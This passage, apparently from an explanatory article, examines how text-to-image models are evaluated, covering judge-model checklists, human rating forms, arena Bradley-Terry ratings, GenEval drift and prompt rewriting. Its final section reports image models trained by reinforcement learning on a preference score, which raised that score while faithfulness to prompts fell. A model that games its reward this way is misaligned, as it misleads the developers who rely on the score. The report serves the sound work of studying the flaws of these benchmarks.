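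All these numbers look more impressive than they are because GenEval 2 mixes easy and hard prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got everything right far more often on three-atom prompts than on ten-atom ones. Ranking the model's 400 rated pictures only by the number of atoms in their prompts, fewest first, would give an area of about 75 without anyone looking at a picture. *What makes a good metric?* warned about this same shortcut. The judge models add a lot beyond it, but 75 is a more realistic baseline than 50.

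The area also measures only whether the scores are in the right order, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Soft-TIFA goes wrong on the size of its scores, giving Gemini 44.6% where people gave it 31.0%. The root in the formula can account for most of that gap. If a judge gives one atom a probability of one in ten million and every other atom a probability of 1, a seven-atom picture still scores 0.1 and a ten-atom picture 0.2, although both are wrong. If Gemini's correct pictures scored close to 1, its wrong ones must have averaged about 0.2 to produce the gap. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem. It put Gemini at 82.8% of details correct, compared with 84.4% by people's count.

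That close match is partly due to errors that cancel out. For actions such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave the four strongest models an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%. Anyone using the automatic scores to find a model's weaknesses would greatly underestimate how well it draws actions.

Ban and colleagues compared their judges' answers with one person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, agreed with the person on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, agreed on 91.9%. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 70%.

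Accuracy on the remaining questions matters more, because these are the ones the picture failed. The two best judges caught between 81% and 85% of these failures. A weaker one, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted 99% of the correct details but also about half of the wrong ones. Errors like these inflate the scores of all image models, especially the worst ones, which narrows the gaps between them. The 93% may not hold on the benchmark itself, because the test pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and ordinary arena prompts, with about 18 questions each. The benchmark's hard prompts have many more questions, and its pictures come from much stronger models.

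Judges also do better on some kinds of question than on others. In 2023, Cho and colleagues' best judge matched people on 83% of questions about whole objects, 67% of questions about counts, 21% of questions about style and 14% of questions about lettering. It answered yes to almost any question about lettering if the picture contained any text. For prompts from real users, it marked about 90% of the details as correct, while people marked fewer than half. Newer judges are better at reading and counting, but part of this disagreement came from requests like "highly detailed", "elegant" or "8k", which people also disagreed about among themselves.

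### What a checklist leaves out

A requirement that the question writer misses can't affect the score. Such omissions are rare on short prompts. In an expert review of 30 of them, DSG's questions covered every atom that people had listed. Long prompts are harder to cover. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions for Arena-T2I Hard, and it produced about 43 per prompt. For Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the original set, they report about 31 per prompt when describing the benchmark but about 10 in this comparison. With either figure, two capable language models disagreed considerably about how many things there were to check in the same prompts.

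All 11 image models scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower when the checklist had more questions, so a score of 0.85 on such a benchmark depends partly on who wrote the checklist. The ranking was much more stable, with no model moving more than one place. On single prompts, though, the models' scores on the two checklists were only moderately correlated, at 0.67 on average. The benchmark is therefore reasonable for comparing models over hundreds of prompts but unreliable for deciding which of two pictures is better.

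The score also loses the prompt's emphasis, because each detail counts in proportion to the number of questions about it. The Vishnu prompt describes what each of the god's eight hands should hold or do, and 11 of its 33 questions concern arms and hands. Three concern the goddess Lakshmi, whom the user wanted on Vishnu's lap. The user may well care more about a missing goddess than a missing conch shell. The dependency rule corrects this a little, since a missing object also loses the points for its attributes. But the rule gives the most weight to objects that the prompt describes at length, which aren't always the ones that matter most.

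An image can also pass every separate question and still be wrong as a whole. The example picture would satisfy all seven atoms even if it showed four white bicycles floating in the air in front of three plastic cows with five legs each. Kamath and colleagues had their annotators judge separately whether the objects were well formed. This kept such faults out of the faithfulness score, but a user would have to look at both results.

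*DEPICT* (2026) combines these approaches to try to fill some of the gaps. A model answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt, and *DEPICT* scores how well the answers agree. When answering from the prompt, the model must describe what a correct picture should show, "not just what the prompt literally spells out". This brings in some implied content, such as cards on a poker table. *DEPICT* also adds VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt, which at least lets the judge model assess the picture as a whole. The drawback is that the standard now includes the judge model's own assumptions about what a correct picture shows.

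### When one company supplies the judge and the contestant

On Arena-T2I Hard, Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions, Gemini 3 Flash answers them, and Gemini 3 Pro Image has the highest score. All three are Google models, which doesn't show that the result is biased but could plausibly bias it in two ways. The questions might focus on the kinds of detail that Google's image model handles well. Gemini 3 Flash might also share the image model's errors if the two share training data. For example, if both associate "peepal tree" with the wrong species, Gemini 3 Flash will pass an image of the wrong tree.

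The second set of questions, written by GPT-5.4, is a good test of whether Gemini's questions favoured Google. If they had, the scores of Google's four image models should have fallen more than the others' under the new questions. They fell by 0.061 on average, compared with 0.069 for the other seven models. OpenAI's two models didn't benefit from questions written by an OpenAI model, as their scores fell by 0.072 and 0.078. xAI's Grok Imagine moved into first place with 0.803, but it is effectively tied with Gemini 3 Pro Image, which scored 0.802.

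The same comparison can't show whether the judge favors Google's models, because Gemini 3 Flash answered both sets of questions. Its 93% accuracy can't show this either, since none of the 100 test pictures came from a Google model. A direct test would be to rescore the 11 models with Qwen3.5-27B, which was nearly as accurate, and see whether Google's models drop relative to the rest. Until someone does that, first place is uncertain, because Gemini 3 Pro Image leads Grok Imagine by only 0.006 on the full benchmark, which a slight bias in the judge could explain. Only a much stronger bias could explain its 0.059 lead over OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in third place.

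## Human raters and public votes

Researchers check automatic scores against human judgements, but those judgements depend a lot on what people are asked. To measure how much, Wiles and colleagues had four models each make a picture for every one of Gecko2K's 2,000 prompts. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, and two Google models, Muse and a later version of Imagen. Forty raters then judged the pictures in four ways, giving about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours of work.

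### Four ways to ask about the same picture

One of the prompts asks for a cartoon cat in a professor's outfit, writing a book with a particular title. The rater's task depends on the form:

- **Rating scale.** The rater answers "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" with a number from 1 to 5.
- **Word by word.** The rater clicks on every word that the picture gets wrong, such as "professor" if the cat is wearing a raincoat. This takes about 30 seconds longer per picture than the rating scale.
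- **Checklist.** The rater answers the questions that Cho and colleagues' DSG method produces from the prompt.
- **Choice between two pictures.** The rater sees two models' pictures side by side and picks the more consistent one.

Raters could also answer "unsure" in every form. All four forms ask about faithfulness, and none asks which picture the rater likes better.

Wiles and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

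$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows their results averaged over the four models, except in the last row, which is averaged over the six pairs of models.

| Form | Pooled prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Checklist | 0.66 | 0.73 |
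| Rating scale | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Choice between two pictures | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Raters agree more when each question is narrow. A rater who has to give the cat picture a single score must decide how much a misspelled title matters compared with a missing jacket, and raters will weigh the two differently.

The low agreement figures for choosing between two pictures may reflect the pictures being compared rather than a flaw in the method. When two pictures follow the prompt equally well, raters have no basis for choosing one, so their answers will vary however careful they are. Raters agree more easily on a rating scale when some of the pictures are excellent and others are terrible.

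### The best and worst models change with the form

These are the average scores on the three forms that rate one picture at a time, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Pooled: words | Pooled: scale | Pooled: checklist | Synthetic: words | Synthetic: scale | Synthetic: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
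| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Muse leads on the synthetic prompts and SDXL on the pooled ones, whether raters use a rating scale, judge the prompt word by word or answer a checklist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is always last on the synthetic prompts. On the pooled prompts, Imagen is last by the rating scale and word by word, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 is last by the checklist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only 0.01 behind SDXL when raters judge the pooled prompts word by word.

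The "unsure" option may explain part of this. On the same pooled prompts, raters using the word-by-word form chose "unsure" for 44% of their ratings of Imagen, compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If "unsure" counts for less than a match, these doubts would lower Imagen's score even where raters found no mistake.

Averages also don't show whether a gap could be due to chance. Wiles and colleagues therefore used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two models prompt by prompt. They called one model better only if equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand times. Averages alone would have made SDXL the winner over Muse on the pooled prompts, but its lead met this standard in only one of the four forms.

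A significance test can't correct for the effect of the form, though. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pooled prompts, all four forms gave a significant result, but the rating scale and the word-by-word form favoured Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the checklist and the direct choice favoured Imagen. The test shows that each result would probably hold up with more prompts of the same kind, so it can't be used to decide which question raters should have been asked.

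The forms often disagree about individual pictures even when they agree about which model is better overall. On the prompts that raters agreed on most, scores from the other three forms predicted which of two pictures raters chose only about 71% of the time.

### Prompts that raters dispute

Some prompts are hard to judge in any form. Wiles and colleagues formed a "reliable" subset by keeping only prompts on which raters' disagreement was less than half of the maximum for every model and each of the three single-picture forms. This left 1,256 of the 2,000 prompts, removing nearly half of the pooled prompts and just over a quarter of the synthetic ones.

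The forms conflict less on this subset. On its synthetic prompts, all four forms gave the same result for every pair of models. On the whole subset, the word-by-word form and the checklist always agreed with each other. But the forms still disagreed on the order of Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pooled prompts, so disputed prompts can't have been the only cause of that conflict.

The drawback is that the remaining prompts are easier to judge and tend to be simpler. Raters agreed about "a red motorcycle" and "two mushrooms" but disagreed about "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal" and a bottle of Irn-Bru on a shelf. The pooled prompts with the most disagreement averaged 173 characters, compared with 54 for those with the most agreement.

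Raters can disagree about a prompt for different reasons. Someone who has never seen Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can look up the bottle to check an image, but there is nowhere to look up what the writer of another prompt meant by a "futuristic" sculpture. The writer could probably tell at a glance which of two sculptures was closer to the idea, while a stranger can only guess. Removing both prompts makes the ratings more consistent, but it also removes some of the cases where the text leaves the writer's intent unclear. A ranking on the remaining prompts shows which model is best at requests that a stranger can check.

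### What published rating studies leave out

The wording of a rating scale also affects how closely raters agree. Otani, Togashi and colleagues, in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), tested two versions on 200 pictures, half of them real photographs. The first asked people to rate quality from "very poor" to "very good", and used vague labels such as "matches somehow" for how well the picture fit its caption. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.18 for quality and 0.07 for caption match. The second asked whether the picture looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one, and used more specific labels for caption match, such as "has a few minor discrepancies". Alpha rose to 0.39 for quality and 0.26 for caption match.

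The choice of raters made an even bigger difference. Otani and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Experienced workers who had not been screened for location or skill took a median of 12 seconds per task and gave Stable Diffusion's pictures 3.81 out of 5 for realism. Workers with the site's "Master" qualification took 25 seconds and gave the same pictures 2.65. They also agreed with each other much more on realism, scoring 0.53 for agreement compared with 0.11. In this case, careless rating raised the model's scores and made them noisier.

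Raters agreed less on difficult prompts. With the better wording and the Master workers, alpha for how well the picture matched the prompt was 0.48 on MS-COCO captions, 0.40 on PartiPrompts and 0.19 on DrawBench. DrawBench separates good models better than MS-COCO captions do, but people find it much harder to judge how well a picture matches one of its prompts.

Few papers at the time gave readers enough information to spot such problems. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Among the 20 that did, 18 stated how many pictures people rated, four stated how many people rated each picture, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 pictures per model. When Otani and colleagues compared four models, rankings from such small samples changed easily with the choice of prompts. One part of their paper says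 more than 100 pictures are needed, and another says more than 500. The right number depends on how close the models are in quality, so comparing today's leading models probably requires more.

Some recent studies are much better documented. *Alchemist* (2025) had three trained assessors compare each pair of pictures on four separate criteria, and tested the results for significance. *KnowVis* reports an alpha of 0.72 for agreement between raters, calculated before anyone reviewed the disputed ratings. Asking raters to settle their differences first would have inflated the figure. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which covers text-heavy pictures, reports agreement for each of its four dimensions and gives an interval for how well its automatic ranking matches the human one. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) adopted Otani and colleagues' recommended approach, rating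 realism and match on separate scales.

Papers that report agreement between raters also show how unreliable the ratings can still be. *CROC* (2025), a test of automatic metrics, divided its crowd workers' ratings into 26 batches. Alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from −0.05 to 0.66 across the batches, even though the workers had to pass attention checks. Three in-house annotators reached 0.60 on a smaller sample. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people judged which values an image expresses. Their alpha was 0.62 when they chose among interpretations drawn from the image, and 0.44 when the interpretations came from the text of the scenario.

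Other teams still publish without any human ratings. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, leaves human ratings to future work and instead reports how well two judge models agree on 46 pairs of images. Agreement between the models can't reveal mistakes that both make. These examples show that better practice exists, but finding out how common it is would take another review like the one from 2023.

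Developers can also cite a public arena instead of running their own study. *Z-Image* (2025) relies on two arenas for its human evaluation. Microsoft AI put its arena result in a headline, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*.

### From votes to ratings

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes the arena run by the company Arena (formerly LMArena) as the largest of its kind. Each vote compares only two models, so the site must combine millions of votes into one ranking.

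It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a single rating R and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The site, which then ranked only language models, first used the Elo system from chess. Elo updates ratings after every game, which suits players whose strength changes over time, but it made the ratings depend on the order of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model treats each model's strength as fixed, so the order no longer matters. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating to make the numbers look like chess ratings. This doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the differences between ratings.

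In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Image had a rating of 1244 and Recraft V4, a model from the company Recraft, had 1109. The formula predicts that Gemini wins this share of their contests:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1109-1244)/400}}=\frac{1}{1+0.46}\approx 0.685$$

Differences in rank can sound much bigger than they are. Gemini was third in the arena and Recraft V4 was 29th, yet voters would still choose Recraft's picture over Gemini's almost a third of the time. In a December 2025 snapshot of LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena*, the model in fifth place could have been anywhere from fourth to tenth, given the margins of error.

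Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). For a model that wins about half its contests, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about 22 rating points. Leading models usually have many more votes, so random error is a smaller problem for them than the quality of the votes.

Careless votes shrink the rating gaps between models. Suppose model A would win 70% of careful votes against model B, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If 15% of all votes are coin flips, A wins only 67%, and its lead shrinks to 123 points. Ratings spread apart when Arena used a language model to remove about 15% of prompts as noisy, with strong models gaining points and weak ones losing them. The removed prompts included a request for a résumé, instructions for a video and the words "Random sfw".

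Votes cast at random shrink the gaps between models but don't put a worse model ahead. A taste shared by many voters can put a worse model ahead, and collecting more votes won't correct the ranking.

A single rating also doesn't show how a model's strength varies with the kind of prompt, so Arena publishes separate rankings for seven categories. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. The overall ranking depends on what visitors ask for, and about 43% of their prompts are for photorealistic or cinematic pictures.

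### Faithfulness and arena rank for 11 systems

Ban and colleagues compared arena ratings with faithfulness scores on Arena-T2I Hard, whose prompts come from the same arena.

| System | Faithfulness | Arena rank | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 | 1244 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 | 1170 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 | 1242 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 | 1109 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 | 1132 |
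| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 14 | 1152 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 | 1115 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 | 1148 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 | 1130 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 | 1151 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 | 1049 |

According to the paper's abstract, high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness". The most obvious example is Recraft V4, which ranks fourth on faithfulness but 29th in the arena. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is in the arena's top 15 despite having the second-lowest faithfulness.

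Across all 11 systems, though, the two rankings are clearly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.64. In 40 of the 54 pairs of systems with different faithfulness scores, the more faithful system also ranks higher in the arena. Ban and colleagues also scored the systems on DPG-Bench and DSG, two sets of easier prompts, and those scores correlate with arena rank about as well, at 0.68 and 0.62. Their statement that a high arena ranking is "no guarantee" of faithfulness therefore fits the data better than their phrase "fail to predict", which is too strong.

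With only 11 systems, the correlation is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.89. It also depends on the systems at the top and bottom. The three most faithful systems are also the top three of the 11 in the arena, and Ideogram 3 is last on both measures. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. Someone choosing between two of those seven would learn little about faithfulness from their arena ranks.

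Ban and colleagues tested only leading commercial systems. Adding weak models, which tend to produce pictures that are both ugly and wrong, would probably raise the correlation. The prompts also differ, because arena ratings cover every kind of request on the site, while Arena-T2I Hard uses only unusually long and demanding ones.

### Do voters overlook details or not need them?

Ban and colleagues conclude that people sometimes favour aesthetics over an exact match to the prompt. An experiment by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, shows that looks can influence such judgements. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the pictures by image quality and the others by aesthetic preference. In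 both groups, people tended to rank a real photograph higher if they found the face more attractive, and the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference.

Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate an arena in which attractive AI-generated faces competed with less attractive real ones. The AI-generated faces led by 131 points when people ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 when they ranked by quality. A 117-point lead means winning about two thirds of the contests. When the researchers reversed the selection, the real faces were slightly more attractive and led by about 12 points across both instructions. The study shows that voters can be influenced by something other than what they were asked to judge. But it was small, and no one had to check a face against a detailed prompt, so we can't infer from it how often beauty outweighs a missing detail in an arena.

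*BAFIS* (2026) used a small arena for pictures of people at work, in which participants voted separately on image quality, match with the prompt and bias after each contest. DALL-E 3 did worse against FLUX.1-dev on image quality than its results on the other two questions would suggest. A site that collects only overall preferences can't detect differences like this, because each visitor combines quality and match in a single vote.

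Limiting votes to one kind of prompt doesn't make them a measure of how well pictures follow their prompts. In the text-rendering ranking from Arena (2026), for example, visitors write prompts that ask for lettering but still vote for the picture they prefer overall. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranks 40th there and GPT Image 1 ranks 58th, although GPT Image 1 was clearly more faithful to its prompts on Arena-T2I Hard.

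Voters may also be right to ignore some details that the checklist counts, especially if a chatbot wrote most of the prompt. Someone who asked a chatbot for "a tense, elegant photo" and pasted in its answer may have no opinion about the 45 mm lens it specified. An image with the right mood deserves that person's vote even if it loses checklist points for the lens.

Voters may also find few errors to notice on more ordinary prompts. On DPG-Bench, which uses prompts of about 67 words, HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 0.947 and Recraft V4 scored 0.956, so voters would have good reason to choose between them on other grounds. The DSG scores fit this explanation less well, as HunyuanImage scored only 0.837 and Recraft 0.914.

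Neither explanation has to apply to most voters. The ratings predict that HunyuanImage beats Recraft in 56% of contests, which would happen if one voter in eight always chose HunyuanImage, for whatever reason, and the rest were evenly split. The face experiment is good evidence that appearance affects some votes, but Ban and colleagues' data don't show whether voters cared about the details they ignored. One way to find out would be to show voters the errors in the picture they chose and ask if they want to change their vote. Those who had overlooked an error they cared about would often switch, unlike those who didn't need the detail.

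### Raters and voters know different things

A paid rater has only the prompt to judge by. If the prompt asks for dogs playing poker, a photograph and an oil painting are equally faithful as long as both get the dogs right. A host who wrote that prompt for a card night would choose the painting immediately. Votes by the people who wrote the prompts can therefore reflect intent that the text leaves out.

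It is hard to tell from public votes why an image won, because voters don't say whether they preferred a painting for its medium, its colours or the dogs in it. Voters may also miss an incorrect count that a rater with a checklist would catch, and some have no particular picture in mind because they only came to compare models. A choice between two pictures measures only preference, although *Chatbot Arena*, a slide deck by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

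Some arenas supply the prompts instead of letting voters write them. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, shows voters a prompt along with two pictures. These voters know no more about the intent behind a prompt than a paid rater does, and they answer a broader question than whether the picture matches the prompt. Alibaba's arena is closer to a rating study than to a public vote, because it uses more than 200 evaluators from different professions and has them consider specific qualities, such as whether the subject and style are right.

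Despite these differences, the arenas can rank the same model first. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and Arena's 29 November 2026 rankings for text rendering and art. So whether voters wrote the prompts may not matter much for the very best model, though it could still matter for models with closer scores. In Arena's art ranking, Sunburst leads the next model by only 4 points, so it would win about 50.6% of their contests.

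## Outdated judges, rewritten prompts and models trained to the score

An arena collects new votes on every model, while an automatic benchmark reuses the same prompts and the same judge, often for years. GenEval dates from 2023, and developers still report it in 2026. A fixed test lets readers compare scores from different papers, as long as a given score keeps the same meaning. Since 2023, though, the look of generated pictures has changed, many developers have begun rewriting prompts before generation, and some have trained their models on the scores.

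### GenEval fails good pictures

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared GenEval's scores with people's judgements. Eight models released since 2022 each made a picture for all 553 prompts, and six of them made a second set from expanded versions of the prompts. Three people judged every picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. These are the results for the original prompts:

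| Model | GenEval's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

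For the two oldest models, GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, so the error is now several times larger than the differences researchers use the benchmark to detect.

A developer who sees an automatic score of 75.4 will conclude that a quarter of the pictures are wrong and that there is plenty left to improve, but people found fault with only 7%. When the models worked from expanded prompts, people gave the four newest scores between 94.8 and 96.7. With 553 pictures per model, each of those scores has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so GenEval's prompts can no longer separate these models, whoever does the judging. Developers could not see this saturation from the automatic scores, which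 ranged from 79.6 to 87.2. FLUX.1-dev, one of the four, came out in August 2024, so developers may have spent more than a year competing over differences that came largely from the judge's mistakes.

Some of the drift is simple arithmetic. Suppose the judge fails a share f of the correct pictures and passes a share g of the wrong ones, and people call a share h of a model's pictures correct. The automatic score then falls short of people's score by

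$$h f-(1-h)\,g$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel when a model gets about half of its pictures right, but when it gets almost everything right, there are hardly any wrong pictures to pass by mistake, so most of the errors are false failures. With f at 20% and g at 19%, the formula gives −2.4 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3.1 for SDXL and 17.3 for Gemini, which is very close to the audit. A judge with those error rates would agree with people on about 81% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, and Ghosh and colleagues measured 83% agreement when they released GenEval. The early scores may therefore have looked accurate only because the errors cancelled, and a judge that never got worse could still have produced most of the drift.

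That can't be the whole explanation, because the same rates predict too large a gap for most of the other models. People rate Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, yet GenEval scores Gemini much lower. It must have failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures, while the figure for Qwen-Image could be as low as 12%. Something about how the pictures look must also affect the scores.

Kamath and colleagues give the example of dining tables, which the MS-COCO photographs used to train GenEval's detector usually show from above, with chairs or people around them. When the prompt asked for a dining table, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew one that the detector recognised with a confidence of 0.91. The detector labelled Bagel's table a bench, with a confidence of 0.86, so GenEval recorded no dining table.

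In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) found many more cases like this. EPIC is a system that checks each picture against a list of requirements and edits or redraws it if something is wrong. GenEval marked 227 of its pictures as failures, and the researchers had GPT-5.5 re-check them. It accepted 190 (84%), including all 19 that GenEval had failed on prompts asking only for one or two objects. GenEval had rejected one picture because it took a red apple for a pink one, and another because it counted three microwaves instead of four. However, GPT-5.5 is itself a judge model. Because it saw only the failures, it could find pictures that GenEval had wrongly failed but not those it had wrongly passed, so the re-check could only raise the score.

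Some developers have stopped relying on these benchmarks. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on an open image model, lists GenEval and DPG-Bench under "Benchmarks We Do Not Use" and gives their results only for reference. The report argues that public benchmarks use prompts that don't resemble real requests, that the top models score so close to the maximum that small differences mean nothing, and that test prompts leak into training data. Leakage is the hardest of these problems to check because few developers publish their training data.

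The report also describes an experimental version of the model that scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version the team released scored 0.85. Its other main example is OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which leads the arena but, according to the report, ranks only in the middle on both GenEval and DPG-Bench. That holds for DPG-Bench, where it comes 13th of 17 in the report's full table, but it comes second of 14 in the GenEval table. Arena votes measure preference, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove that a faithfulness score is wrong. The audit is much better evidence against GenEval because it used people's direct judgments of faithfulness, but it didn't cover DPG-Bench.

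### Expanded prompts, original checklist

Prompt rewriting changes what a benchmark measures even when the judge makes no mistakes. The model draws from the expanded prompt, while the judge compares the picture with the original. The Kamath and colleagues audit shows how much this can add, again according to people:

| Model | Original prompts | Expanded prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 95.3 | 22.2 |
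| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 92.8 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 85.9 | 10.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 95.1 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 96.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 94.8 | 2.4 |

FLUX.1-dev goes from last place to second. If one paper rewrites the prompts and another doesn't, the difference between their scores is very weak evidence about the image models.

In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated why expansion helps. Developers now train most image models on long captions written by vision-language models, so a short prompt is unlike most of the text these models learned from. A version of the researchers' own model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on GenEval's original prompts. Pasting each prompt 12 times in a row raised the score to 0.49, and expanding the prompts with a language model raised it to 0.73. Repeating a prompt adds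 no information, so more than half of the gain from expansion could come from length alone. A version trained on short captions instead scored higher on the original prompts, at 0.47, but reached only 0.60 on the expanded ones.

For their final model, the researchers wrote much more detailed rewriting instructions. The instructions list "Object Detectability" as a goal and require clear gaps between objects so that detection software can distinguish them. The language model must also expand short prompts to 75 to 150 words by inventing textures, materials and lighting. In one example, "A red cake" becomes a three-tiered cake with glossy frosting on a polished silver stand, against a plain grey background. In another, the user wants a poster with a long sentence on it, surrounded by a forest with waterfalls, fairies and 50 glowing animals. The rewritten prompt reduces the forest to a blurred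 border so that the lettering comes out clearly. This would not lower the score on a benchmark that measures only the lettering, but the user would lose most of the scene they described.

Whether the extra detail helps the user depends on what they left open and why. Someone who would be happy with any decent red cake benefits, because without the expansion they might not get a red cake. The card-night host, who never mentioned oil paint, would lose out, because the i1 instructions ask for realistic studio or natural lighting when a short prompt doesn't name an art style.

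A benchmark can't distinguish these two users. Comparing the picture with the original prompt is the right way to measure faithfulness, since otherwise a rewriter could drop a difficult requirement and make the test easier for the model. But this comparison also lets the rewriter add anything that doesn't contradict the prompt without affecting the score.

Sometimes the user does want the rewriter to make the decisions. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested models on very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the share of tasks that GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst got completely right rose from 14.9% to 33.0% overall and from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that require a hidden calculation, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts. The person asking for the dice presumably doesn't care which numbers they show as long as the total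 is right, so a language model that works out a combination is doing what they wanted. A weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall. A score obtained with rewriting therefore measures a particular rewriter and image model together.

Rewriters also tend to add details that nobody requested. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model inspect failed pictures and write better prompts. The median prompt length rose from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and between 59% and 74% of the revisions added a new setting or lighting. The researchers then told the rewriter to favour sunsets. When a prompt for "four brown monkeys" produced a picture of three, the rewriter corrected the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden evening light.

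Image models can pick up such habits permanently. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to imitate what it drew from the revised prompts, the share of sunset pictures rose from 2.2% to over 80% within five rounds, with little or no improvement in faithfulness. They avoided this by training only on the difference between two versions of the revised prompt, one with the correct number of monkeys and one with the wrong number. Both versions described the same scenery, so it cancelled out, and sunsets stayed below 4%. With an ordinary rewriter, the method raised the model's GenEval 2 score by 11 points. A model can therefore learn a correction without the added scenery, but a developer who looks only at the benchmark score would have no reason to look for the sunsets.

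### Scores as training targets

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train image models on automatic scores. The model makes several pictures for each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program gives high scores to pictures with flaws it can't detect, training will make those flaws more common.

Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 ordinary arena prompts, with HPSv3 as the only score. HPSv3 is a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, based on about a million human comparisons. After 1,000 training steps, HPSv3 scores had risen by 33% but faithfulness to the prompts had fallen by about 14%, even though the people who made those comparisons had considered faithfulness as well as looks. Training on a faithfulness checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but didn't improve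 the preference scores.

People probably wouldn't have preferred the HPSv3-trained model's pictures to the untrained model's. Gemini 3 Flash, which compared pictures on both faithfulness and quality, chose the HPSv3-trained model's only 32.9% of the time. Human voters didn't compare those two models directly, but they compared each with a third version, trained on faithfulness and preference together. They chose the third version over the HPSv3-trained model 63.0% of the time and over the untrained one 55.9% of the time, which suggests they would also have leaned towards the untrained model, though less strongly than Gemini did.

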